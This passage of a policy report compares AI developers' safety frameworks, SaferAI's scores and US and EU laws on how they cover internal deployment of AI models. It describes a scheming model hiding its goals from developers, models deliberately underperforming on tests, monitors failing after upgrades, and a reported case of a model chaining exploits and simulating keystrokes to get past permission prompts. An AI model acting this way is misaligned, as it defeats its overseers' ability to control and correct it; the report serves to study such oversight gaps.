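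Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks at how a control could fail by being absent, wrong or badly timed. In one example, the safety team shuts an agent down only after it has done damage. The delay comes from a slow approval procedure or an alert waiting in a queue, not from a technical error. Carlucci and colleagues found one useful figure in public documents, a delay of about 30 minutes between the end of an agent's session and human review, but they would have needed a much more detailed account of a real company's controls to complete the analysis.

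The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) asks whether safeguards can weaken through normal work. It suggested four ways:

- Staff grant more exceptions and remove alerts that rarely find anything, while the amount of code to review grows.
- The company upgrades the model, but its monitors remain calibrated to the old one.
- Tests and documentation written by the agent gradually become the standard by which people judge its later work.
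- Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with the code, and tend to confirm it instead of judging the code independently.

Relying on public information limited this analysis the most, because FRAM requires observing how people actually work, and the researchers had only companies' descriptions of how work should go. The method also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the controls, so it complements Apollo's scenario but cannot replace it.

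Carlucci and colleagues ask for two kinds of disclosure. The first is a description of the control structure complete enough to show who holds each responsibility. The second is regular data on whether the controls still work: how much agent activity the monitors cover, how long it takes to act on an alert, how much agent-written code each reviewer handles, and how many exceptions to the rules are in force and for how long. The public would see summaries, and an auditor would see the full data in confidence. A framework document could not supply the second kind of disclosure, because the data change from month to month.

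Their sources also show that practice had changed since Apollo's report. By March 2026, OpenAI reported that it monitored about 99.9 per cent of its internal coding-agent traffic and that this monitoring had led to around 1,000 moderate-severity escalations over five months.

### Whether silence on weaker models is proportionate

Developers have a good reply to much of this criticism. Their frameworks attach duties to capability thresholds, and most models that employees try out are far below them. Requiring a board decision and a full set of tests for every experimental model would slow research and take evaluators away from riskier models. Leaving weaker models out of the frameworks may therefore be deliberate and proportionate. In the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Christopher Painter of METR calls such commitments "an elegant way" of using capability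 tests to manage risk.

Apollo accepts most of this reasoning. Stix and colleagues base their own measures on "tripwires", so a company need not adopt safeguards until a test shows a worrying ability. They also intend the measures for only a small subset of systems. The remaining disagreement is about what a company must do before it knows whether a model belongs in that subset.

The reply holds for safeguards on a model that the company has tested and found to be weak, because a model that cannot carry out long projects unaided could not complete the scheming scenario. But the reply does not justify skipping the test, since a company needs some evidence before it can rely on a model being below a threshold. A brief check before staff get access, with full evaluation only for models that come close to the threshold, would satisfy both sides. American rules on new chemicals work in a similar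 way. A firm that makes small quantities only for research is exempt from the full notification procedure, but according to Stix and colleagues it must still assess the health risks and inform the employees it exposes.

Testing first is still not enough. Collman and colleagues note that a test shows the least a model can do, and that a capable model may deliberately underperform. Google DeepMind's early-warning tests, which should raise an alert before a model reaches a threshold, provide some margin against ordinary error but much less against a model hiding its abilities. A framework that relies entirely on thresholds is therefore weakest in the scenario that worries Apollo most.

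Proportionality also cannot explain gaps in protection above a threshold. At Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, for example, the 2024 text guaranteed only protection against theft. For the power scenario, Stix and colleagues propose "coup evaluations", which would measure a model's ability and tendency to help in seizing power, but others would still have to develop them. Until such tests exist, a framework could hardly attach duties to their results. Much of the danger also depends on who has access to the model, which a test of the model cannot measure.

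Whether frameworks should cover the gradual problems found with FRAM is harder to judge. These problems can begin with a weak agent, whose tests and code remain in use after a stronger model replaces it. While the agent is weak, they are mainly engineering problems and arguably outside the scope of a framework about catastrophic risk. A company could reasonably leave them out, provided its framework required it to recheck the safeguards at each upgrade.

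### Missing safeguards and the likelihood of harm

Finding an open path to harm shows that a framework's text lacks a safeguard, but not how often harm would occur that way. Apollo's scheming scenario requires a model to have misaligned goals, hide them from its developers, obtain wide access and remain undetected for a long time. Stix and colleagues argue that each step is plausible but do not estimate the probability that all of them occur.

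Carlucci and colleagues decline to give probabilities because there is no agreed way to break loss of control into measurable steps and no past catastrophe from which to calculate a rate. They say numbers drawn from public documents would look more reliable than they were. For the same reason, they do not rank the hazards they found, which leaves a developer with a long list and no guidance on where to begin.

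Collman and colleagues take the opposite view, that even a rough guess is better than none, because a 20 per cent chance of disaster calls for very different decisions from a 0.2 per cent chance. But they are asking the companies for these estimates, and the companies have incident records and monitoring data that outside researchers lack. Both positions imply that the companies should make the estimates.

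Evidence about single steps has started to appear. Carlucci and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of how Mythos Preview got around its restrictions by, among other things, chaining exploits to reach the internet and simulating keystrokes to get past permission prompts. According to the podcast host Wiblin (2026), a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to work out how a model could launch a rogue deployment there, as part of METR's newer work on unreleased models.

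## Scored rubrics applied to the framework texts

Threat scenarios help show which safeguards matter, but to compare how close each company's framework comes to having them, a reviewer has to judge every framework against the same criteria. In a scored rubric, the reviewer scores each framework on each criterion and often combines the scores into a total. The total is easy to quote and track over time, but it depends on which criteria the reviewer chose. Neither of the two rubrics below has a criterion for internal deployment.

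### A rubric that left the grading to others

Alaga and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, proposed their rubric in September 2024. They group seven criteria under three questions and break each criterion into two to four indicators.

| Question | Criteria | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? | Credibility, robustness | Causal pathways, empirical evidence, expert opinion; safety margins, redundancies, stress testing, revisions |
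| Will the company follow it? | Feasibility, compliance, empowerment | Difficulty, competence, resources; ownership, incentives, monitoring, oversight; access to resources, autonomy |
| Can outsiders check? | Transparency, external scrutiny | Clarity, comprehensiveness, rationales; expert review, implementation audits |

Graders score each criterion from A to F based on how fully the framework meets it, how much room for improvement is left, and whether the company's effort is in proportion to the stakes. A framework with a C meets the core of the criterion, but the company's effort falls just short of what the stakes require.

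None of the 21 indicators concerns internal deployment, but a grader could consider it under two of them. For "causal pathways", the grader looks for a logical link between the parts of the framework and an acceptable level of risk. A framework that requires nothing before release has no such link for Apollo's scheming scenario. For "clarity", the grader considers whether two people could interpret the same commitment differently. They could if the framework doesn't define "deployment", which may or may not include use by staff. A grader who considered neither point would still have applied the rubric correctly.

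Alaga and colleagues expected this kind of disagreement. They warn that many of their criteria are hard to measure objectively, that the list is probably incomplete, and that graders may struggle to tell six grades apart. They also give every criterion the same weight while admitting that some matter more than others.

Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to apply their rubric. The cheapest is a survey, ideally of more than 20 independent experts. In a Delphi study, experts grade the frameworks, discuss their reasons in a workshop and may then change their grades, although they may defer to prominent colleagues instead of following the best argument. In an audit, a third party sees confidential documents and talks to key staff. An audit would tell outsiders the most about internal deployment, because several of the criteria concern conditions inside the company, such as whether the people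 who carry out the framework are protected from interference by the product team. The paper grades only five invented frameworks, as an illustration.

### SaferAI's scores for twelve companies

SaferAI then scored real frameworks. In the December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria and published their reasons for each score, along with suggested improvements, in more than 100,000 words. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and deliberately set a standard that no AI company yet meets.

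The possible marks are 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100 per cent. A company gets 0 for not mentioning the subject of a criterion, 10 for only acknowledging it, and 50 for a structured approach with important gaps. The steps are smaller at the ends of the scale because Stelling and colleagues wanted to separate silence from a passing mention. One researcher marked the criteria on governance and another marked the rest. Two others then checked the marks for consistency between companies.

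The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions. Risk identification covers how a company decides which dangers to consider and how it determines the ways they could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurements would show it has reached that limit. Risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring, and risk governance covers who decides, who checks and who is informed.

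| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
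| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best practice of all peers | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

For the last row, Stelling and colleagues took the highest mark any company earned on each criterion and combined these marks using the same weights. A company that copied all its peers' best provisions would score 54 per cent, three times the median. They take this as a sign that much better frameworks are already feasible. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow practices such as risk committees and internal audit from banking or aviation. In risk analysis, the combined best marks reach only 39 per cent, possibly because nobody has yet developed the methods.

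The smaller developers do better on some criteria than their total scores suggest. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI received the highest mark. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders have something to learn from the others, or that companies with weaker models can more easily make ambitious promises because they are less likely to have to keep them.

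The figure of 54 per cent is less encouraging for internal deployment, because a company could adopt all of those best provisions without promising to do anything before its employees start using a model. None of the 65 criteria requires such a promise.

### Where internal deployment could affect a mark

The word "internal" appears often in SaferAI's criteria, but it refers to a company's own testers, auditors and assessments, never to the company's use of a model. Stelling and colleagues do not define "deployment" either. They define deployment measures in their glossary as safeguards against unauthorised use of deployed systems and give a know-your-customer policy as one example, which suggests they mainly had release in mind. Several of their criteria require a step "pre-deployment", so those criteria have the same ambiguity as the frameworks.

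Internal deployment can therefore affect a score only through criteria written for other purposes. The table lists the most relevant ones, with the points each can add to a total of 100. It includes xAI and Magic as examples of weaker frameworks because METR quoted both companies on internal use. "Assurance processes" is SaferAI's term for evidence that a model will not cause harm despite being able to. The row on evidence and plans combines three criteria.

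| Criterion | Points available | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI | Magic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the company evaluates its models | 1.25 | 100% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 50% |
| Policy on halting if safeguards fall short | 3.25 | 50% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 25% |
| Standards that assurance processes must meet | 1.46 | 10% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Evidence and plans for assurance processes | 3.75 | 14% | 30% | 22% | 0% | 5% |
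| Precise safeguards against misuse | 2.63 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Procedure for decisions to proceed or stop | 1.56 | 75% | 75% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Sharing of evaluation results | 1.06 | 90% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |

The marks for evaluation frequency show that a score can be a poor measure of how well a framework covers internal deployment. Anthropic gets full marks because it is the only company that commits to testing both at fixed intervals and as computing power grows, a schedule that applies whether or not it releases the model. OpenAI gets no marks because it does not make clear how often it runs tests. Its framework explicitly covers significant agents that OpenAI deploys only internally, but the company gets no credit for this under any criterion.

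To earn full marks on halting from SaferAI, a company must promise to pause development or deployment until its safeguards are good enough, and describe how it would withdraw a model already in use. This is close to the power that Carlucci and colleagues found missing from public documents, although SaferAI does not specify that withdrawal should include staff access. OpenAI promises to stop development at its highest threshold but does not address withdrawal. Anthropic mentions withdrawal only as a last resort.

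Companies do much better on describing how they make decisions. Ten of the 12 score at least 50 per cent, and Meta and Amazon are among the six with 75 per cent. But the passages that METR quotes from these two companies concern approval for release and the decision to launch. A company can therefore score well on decision-making with a procedure that internal deployment would never trigger.

The criterion on sharing results suits internal models better. SaferAI expects a company to notify the authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold, which can happen long before release. Anthropic scores 90 per cent, partly because it promises to tell the US government when a model needs more than its baseline protections. OpenAI scores 75 per cent for publishing results at "major deployments", but does not promise to alert anyone when a model reaches the company's highest capability threshold.

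In a few places SaferAI gives credit for rules or measurements that concern internal use, but for a different reason. For example, Meta's limit on access to a critical model earns it 75 per cent on a criterion about security standards. When scoring Meta's evidence that its misuse safeguards work, Stelling and colleagues note that Meta promises to stress-test them only for models it is not considering for external release. They treat this as a shortcoming, which it is for customers, but for employees the promise may be one of the few aimed specifically at models that stay inside the company.

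SaferAI gives OpenAI 25 per cent for numerical risk thresholds, partly because OpenAI defines one for AI that improves itself. A model crosses this threshold by producing a generational improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. The definition is unusually precise, but a company could observe such a speed-up only by using the model in its own research. On this measure alone, OpenAI would confirm that a model had crossed the threshold only after months of internal deployment. SaferAI scores how precise a threshold is, but not how early it would give a warning.

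Protection for employees who report problems also matters because, when a model never leaves the company, its staff may be the only people who know that something has gone wrong. Anthropic and G42 each score 90 per cent for anonymous reporting and related measures, xAI and Microsoft score 75 per cent, and Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon score zero. The criterion is worth less than one point of the total score.

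### How many points internal deployment is worth

Google DeepMind's score shows how SaferAI builds a total. Half of the mark for risk treatment comes from safeguards and half from monitoring. Within safeguards, security counts for 35 per cent, protection against misuse for 35 per cent and assurance processes for 30 per cent. Google DeepMind's marks on these are 25, 40 and 22, which gives:

0.35 × 25 + 0.35 × 40 + 0.30 × 22 = 29.35

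It scores 24 for monitoring, so risk treatment comes to about 27 per cent. The four dimensions (22, 21, 27 and 12) average 20.5, and SaferAI's published total of 20 differs only because of rounding.

The points available for any criterion follow from the same weights. Assurance processes make up 30 per cent of half of a quarter of the total:

0.30 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.0375, or 3.75 points out of 100

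The rows in the table above are worth 15 points, and Google DeepMind already has a little over four of those points. If thorough coverage of internal deployment earned it full marks in every row, it would gain 10.7 points and rise from 20 to about 31 per cent, just behind OpenAI. This is a very generous estimate, because full marks would also require work that has little to do with internal deployment, such as publishing every evaluation. Google DeepMind could also earn many of the same points by writing only about models it plans to release.

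More realistically, Google DeepMind could add a section to its framework promising to count staff use as deployment, run its full set of tests before ordinary employees get access, restrict and monitor what they do, and publish a summary of each approval naming the executive who gave it. This would satisfy all five coverage points, provided the executive could also withdraw access.

On SaferAI's criteria, the wider definition of deployment would earn nothing. The test before staff access would probably earn nothing either, since the criterion on timing concerns tests repeated at set intervals and at set increases in computing power. The promise to restrict and monitor staff use might raise the mark for safeguards against misuse from 50 to 75 per cent. The promise to publish each approval might do the same for two marks, those for decision procedures and shared results. Together the three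 increases would add:

0.25 × (2.63 + 1.56 + 1.06) = 1.3 points

By comparison, SaferAI gives Amazon about 2.4 points for a precise description of its security measures, which runs to nearly three pages and names specific encryption standards. A company could therefore rise further in SaferAI's ranking by describing security measures such as encryption than by closing the gap on internal deployment.

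SaferAI set the weights according to its own view of what matters for managing risk. A reader who worries mainly about internal deployment could reasonably choose other weights and recalculate the totals, because the individual marks are public. Some of the printed subtotals do not follow from the printed weights. For example, Naver's three marks for risk indicators should combine to about 5 per cent, but the table gives 15. Correcting this would lower Naver's total by about half a point. Errors of this size hardly affect the comparison between strong and weak frameworks, but they could matter when comparing companies one point apart.

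### Discretionary wording

SaferAI marks "we may consider" lower than "we will". Stelling and colleagues reason that, before a dangerous model exists, a framework should settle what the company will do, so that staff, regulators and the public can examine the plan in advance. They can't do this if the company keeps its options open.

Some of the discretion comes from how the commitments are worded. Google DeepMind's safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" after a model is on the market. G42 will consult outside experts on its evaluations "as deemed appropriate". In an emergency xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", but only if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". Every part of xAI's sentence leaves room for judgement, yet xAI scores 50 per cent for its halting policy, which is odd because OpenAI gets the same score for a much firmer commitment.

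Companies also postpone some decisions about safeguards, describing them in detail for the models they already have but in general terms for more dangerous ones. Anthropic sets out precise measures against misuse at its lower safety level, but mostly desired outcomes at the next. OpenAI lists "potential safeguards" for models with high capability without committing to any of them, and Google DeepMind lists measures that its response "may include". All three score 50 per cent on this criterion. SaferAI thus gives substantial credit for optional measures, so its scores are a limited guide to binding promises.

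Final authority usually stays with senior executives. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination". OpenAI scores 90 per cent for its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews evidence and advises on risk, but the company's leaders may decide without it. A committee of OpenAI's board can review their decisions, and the board can reverse them. This oversight is a real check on public releases, but it would be weaker for internal deployment if nobody had to tell the committee that staff access was about to expand.

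Companies also give themselves flexibility by comparing their risks with those of competitors. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a competitor had a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protections, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. Anthropic promised that it would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

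The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defends such flexibility, arguing that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. Others worry that each company that lowers its standard gives the next an excuse to do the same. Considering competitors' models makes sense for misuse, since a criminal who can already get help from one model gains little from a second. It makes much less sense for internal deployment, because if a scheming model corrupts its own developer's code, the harm is no smaller because a competitor also has a dangerous model.

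Discretion is defensible, since a company that commits too early may end up following a bad rule. Stelling and colleagues accept that vague and changing promises can be appropriate if frameworks are mainly a way for companies to learn. They conclude only that the current texts are better suited to learning than to holding anyone to account. They also accept that an independent audit can make up for a weak public promise, and they give credit for such audits on some criteria.

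That substitute is mostly missing too. Only G42 and Anthropic firmly commit to regular outside reviews of whether they follow their frameworks, and Anthropic's reviews cover only whether it followed its procedures, not whether the results were good. None of the 12 companies promises to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference, so all score zero on that criterion.

Wording that leaves a safeguard to the company's discretion matters more for internal deployment than for release, because outsiders have little other evidence of what the company does internally. Magic writes that its misuse detection "may also apply" to internal usage, and nobody outside Magic can check whether it does, whereas testers can find out whether a company added a filter it said it may add to a public product.

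### Thin safeguards against loss of control

Assurance processes are the part of SaferAI's rubric most relevant to concerns about scheming. They include ways to measure whether a model is inclined to cause harm, techniques to detect deception from its inner workings, and controls meant to keep it safe even if it has bad intentions. Within risk treatment, companies score lowest on these processes, with a median of 6 per cent, compared with about 28 per cent for security measures and 25 per cent for safeguards against misuse. METR's inventory showed the same imbalance.

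A company that has not solved the problem can still earn credit from SaferAI by admitting that its current methods are not good enough, stating the capability level at which it will need better ones, and setting technical milestones with deadlines. It should also state its assumptions, such as that a model is not deliberately underperforming in tests or that its written reasoning reflects how it reached an answer, and explain how it has tested those assumptions.

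No company comes close to this. Anthropic commits to developing "an affirmative case" for safety but gives no plan for doing so. Google DeepMind sets two levels of instrumental reasoning, which concern a model's ability to pursue hidden aims and undermine human control, and says it is "actively researching approaches" to models at the higher level. It is the only company to divide misalignment into levels, and it scores highest for acknowledging that its safeguards rest on assumptions. But it calls its misalignment thresholds "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and sets no acceptable level of risk for them.

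OpenAI scores highest, at 30 per cent. It lists five conditions, at least some of which should hold for a misaligned model to be safe to use. One is that the model "is not capable of carrying out tasks autonomously". Stelling and colleagues object that these conditions describe desirable behaviour rather than a measurable standard. In practice, the autonomy condition would fail for the internal models that are most useful in AI research, because companies want internal models largely for their ability to write code and run experiments unaided.

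The low marks partly reflect the state of the science. Security teams can follow established protocols, but nobody has a proven method for containing a highly capable model that works against its developer. Companies can still be faulted for leaving out a plan, because they need no scientific breakthrough to write that they lack adequate methods and will not go beyond a certain point until they have them. xAI, Naver and Cohere score zero on all three criteria covering evidence, plans and assumptions.

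Unlike most of the other companies that omit a danger, Cohere explains why it leaves the subject out. It excludes risks from autonomous models because it considers the research on them immature and short of clear theoretical threat models. Apollo's researchers would surely disagree with this reasoning.

Even high marks here would not show that a company applied its methods in time. Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind leave unclear whether assurance processes must be in place before a model gets close to a critical capability. A company could still address this before release by delaying the launch. If its engineers already use the model, the company would have to have delayed their access, and SaferAI does not make that a condition.

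### How much weight the scores can bear

SaferAI scores companies on whether they have made a commitment and how detailed it is. Stelling and colleagues warn that this does not show whether the commitment is any good. A company could define its capability thresholds clearly but set them too high to catch a dangerous model, or promise an audit and then choose an auditor that isn't independent.

The scores also don't measure what a company does in practice. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without the usual safety documentation, although its framework included a commitment to share evaluation results. A company may also take precautions with internal models that it has never written into its framework. SaferAI scores only the framework, so it would not count OpenAI's monitoring of nearly all its internal coding-agent traffic, which OpenAI reported in March 2026. This rule makes the comparison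 fairer to small companies that publish little, but it leaves out much of the recent evidence on internal deployment.

Scores can also depend on which document reviewers treat as the framework. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, but Stelling and colleagues scored its Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive. California's law requires developers to describe how they review extensive internal use, so some companies may put their most relevant promises in compliance documents that this kind of scoring leaves out.

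Scoring takes judgement, as the equal marks for xAI and OpenAI on halting suggest. Stelling and colleagues concede that reasonable people could disagree over whether a passage deserves 25 or 50 per cent. Publishing the reasons for every mark helps, because a critic can dispute a single decision without rejecting the whole study. They also disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. G42 came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI may simply have given good advice, but G42 had help from the people who later set the scoring criteria, so its rank is weak evidence that it manages risk better than the companies below it.

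SaferAI rates Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to the evidence considered, since other reviewers also give credit for safety research and reports on individual models. Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments about modelling threats and monitoring released models, while Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary wording. SaferAI's approach is better for judging what a company has committed to do. However, the order of these two companies reveals little about their coverage of internal deployment, because neither company's position resulted from its rules on staff use.

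Comparisons over time need similar care. In July 2025, Semafor reported SaferAI's ratings as 35 per cent for Anthropic, 33 for OpenAI, 22 for Meta, 20 for Google DeepMind and 18 for xAI. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both fallen since SaferAI's first ratings in October 2024. Part of that fall may come from a change of method, because in 2024 SaferAI considered everything the companies had published, including research papers. By December 2025, Anthropic, Meta and xAI had fallen one or two points from their July ratings. SaferAI attributes some lower marks to companies weakening their commitments between versions.

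The scores also go out of date quickly. SaferAI's 34 per cent for Anthropic refers to version 2.2 of the company's policy, from May 2025. Anthropic has since replaced that version, so its marks in the tables above describe a text that is no longer in force. The newer *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, has a chapter on risk reports, with rules on their scope, timing and external review.

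## Reviews that measure frameworks against the law

A reviewer can compare a framework with the law by listing what the law requires it to contain and checking whether the company has included it. A company with a low score from SaferAI can object that it never agreed to the criteria and weights, which SaferAI chose itself, but it can't make that objection to legal requirements. The method works well for internal deployment because California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires frameworks to cover internal use.

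### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), each of these companies must publish a safety framework and describe in it how it "approaches" ten subjects. Three of the ten bear directly on models that the company has not released:

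- reviewing risk assessments and the adequacy of safeguards when the company decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally"
- assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight
- securing the weights of unreleased models against theft or tampering, by insiders as well as outsiders

A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as a model evading its developer's control. Apollo's scheming scenario would qualify if the harm were large enough. The slow weakening of safeguards that Carlucci and colleagues describe fits the definition less easily, because it may never produce one identifiable incident.

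The statute requires a company to describe how it reviews the adequacy of its safeguards, but not to state a conclusion. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a policy think tank, describes the law as stricter, saying that before a company uses a model extensively, it must explain why it believes its safeguards are adequate.

SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so use by a company's own staff is not deployment. This matters most for disclosure, because a large developer must publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk when it deploys a new model. A model used only inside the company doesn't trigger this requirement. Instead, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule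 the company chooses, and they are exempt from the state's public records law.

According to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments to the bill removed risk assessments for internally used models from the public disclosure requirements. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, and to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Most of the listed incidents involve death or injury. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This category could therefore apply to a model that only employees have used. The state's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use.

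SB 53 also requires companies to comply with their own frameworks, which makes promises that were voluntary under the Seoul commitments enforceable in California. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company in this category.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after she and the legislature agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she has since signed the amendments, which bring the act close to California's law and take effect on 1 January 2027.

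Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but some duties begin a year later, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The signed act keeps both of California's provisions on internal use, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The other details of the Illinois law below come from the version of the bill that the state Senate passed (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

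| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the duty to publish a framework | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| What the company must describe | How it "approaches" internal use | "In detail" how it "handles" internal use | How it "approaches" internal use |
| Summaries of internal-use assessments | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, unless the regulator agrees to another schedule | Every three months, unless the regulator agrees to another schedule |
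| Deadline for reporting critical incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |

The three states word the framework duty almost identically, but a regulator could rely on the words "in detail" in New York's law. A company that writes one general sentence about internal use has arguably described its approach, as California requires. It would have more trouble arguing that it had described that approach in detail.

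New York's regulator also has more powers. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, an office within the Department of Financial Services will implement the act and may adopt rules for doing so, including additional reporting requirements. The office could use these rules to clarify vague terms. As in California, the Attorney General can seek penalties when a company fails to follow its framework. Large developers must also file a statement with the office every two years that names their owners and contacts but need not list the models they are running. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed.

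### Whether European law reaches internal models

The European Union's AI Act imposes special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Developers can demonstrate compliance by following the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which requires signatories to write a safety framework.

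When writing their frameworks, signatories must consider the models they use as well as those they are developing or offering to others. The framework must specify when the company will run quick evaluations during a model's life, and the Code suggests "user access" as one way to define these points. A company could therefore promise a new evaluation whenever the number of employees with access passes a certain level, but it may also choose other triggers, such as computing power or elapsed time. The Code requires a full risk assessment at least before the company places the model on the market.

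The Code's strongest provision for internal deployment is Measure 4.2, in which signatories promise to proceed with the development or use of a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. None of the three American laws contains such a condition. But the companies set their own criteria for what is acceptable, and Kwon and Casper point out that a company could describe its internal environment as low-risk and apply weaker safeguards there.

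All of this depends on whether the AI Act covers the model. This is easier to settle for a model that a company will later sell in Europe, because the duties on covered models apply throughout the model's life, including the months before release. It is harder to settle for a model that never leaves the company. Matteo Pistillo, one of the researchers behind Apollo's threat scenarios, calls that question open in the legal memorandum *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), because the Act does not expressly say that internal models fall within its scope.

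The argument that the EU AI Act covers internal deployment starts with Article 2, which applies the Act to companies that put an AI system "into service" in the EU. The Act's definition of that phrase includes supplying a system for the company's own use. For general-purpose models, however, Article 2 mentions only placing them on the market. Recital 97, an explanatory passage, addresses this difference by treating a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A model normally has to be built into such a system before engineers can use it to edit code and start training runs.

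Recital 97 then makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But the next sentence says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", so the exception seems not to cover them. A company could still contest this reading, because a recital helps courts interpret a law but does not create duties.

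Companies could also rely on the Act's two research exemptions. The first covers systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper, drawing on Pistillo's work, argue that it is meant for systems such as models built for safety experiments, and that using AI to speed up the development of commercial models should not qualify. The second covers research and testing before a system goes into service. Pistillo reads it as exempting work done before internal deployment, but not internal deployment itself.

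"Own use" also has to be use in the EU, and many leading developers are based in the United States. The Act might not cover a model on this basis if only staff in California use it, although Pistillo also considers a provision that applies the Act where a system's output is used in the EU.

### Kwon and Casper's three gaps

Kwon and Casper compared four sets of rules in January 2026: the AI Act with its Code of Practice, SB 53, the RAISE Act, and a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. For each, they asked whether an internal system would trigger any duties, whether assessments would keep up as the system changed, and what the regulator would find out. They did not check any company's framework against these rules.

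The California and New York laws both refer to using a model "extensively" without defining the word, which could refer to the number of users, the length of use, how closely the model is tied into other systems, or how much staff rely on its work. The federal bill has a more basic problem, because it would prohibit companies from deploying systems that do not comply but defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody. A company could break its duty to take part in government evaluations and still use the system internally without violating the prohibition.

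Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then changes daily in February by training it on internal data and connecting it to new tools. By March its abilities may be different, though no single change was large enough for the company to consider significant. The quarterly summary that SB 53 requires is only a snapshot, so it does not keep pace with such a system.

Kwon and Casper also criticise a provision of SB 53 that lets companies decide when a model is "substantially modified" enough to require new disclosures. The problem is worse for internal models than they suggest, because these disclosures are the transparency reports that a company must issue when it deploys a model to third parties. No change to a purely internal model would require one, however the company defined "substantially". The European Code is better on this point. Signatories must update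 their reports when a model's capabilities change materially, such as when it gains access to more tools, although the company itself judges what is material.

**Regulators' lack of information.** California's regulator receives summaries rather than the underlying test data and cannot check them independently. In Europe, a company must submit the detailed report on a model only when it places that model on the market. For a purely internal model, the EU's AI Office, which supervises these developers, mainly receives the framework, and this need only be a "high-level description" of the company's processes. The federal bill would let officials demand code, training data and weights, but they would first need to know that the system existed. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data in real time.

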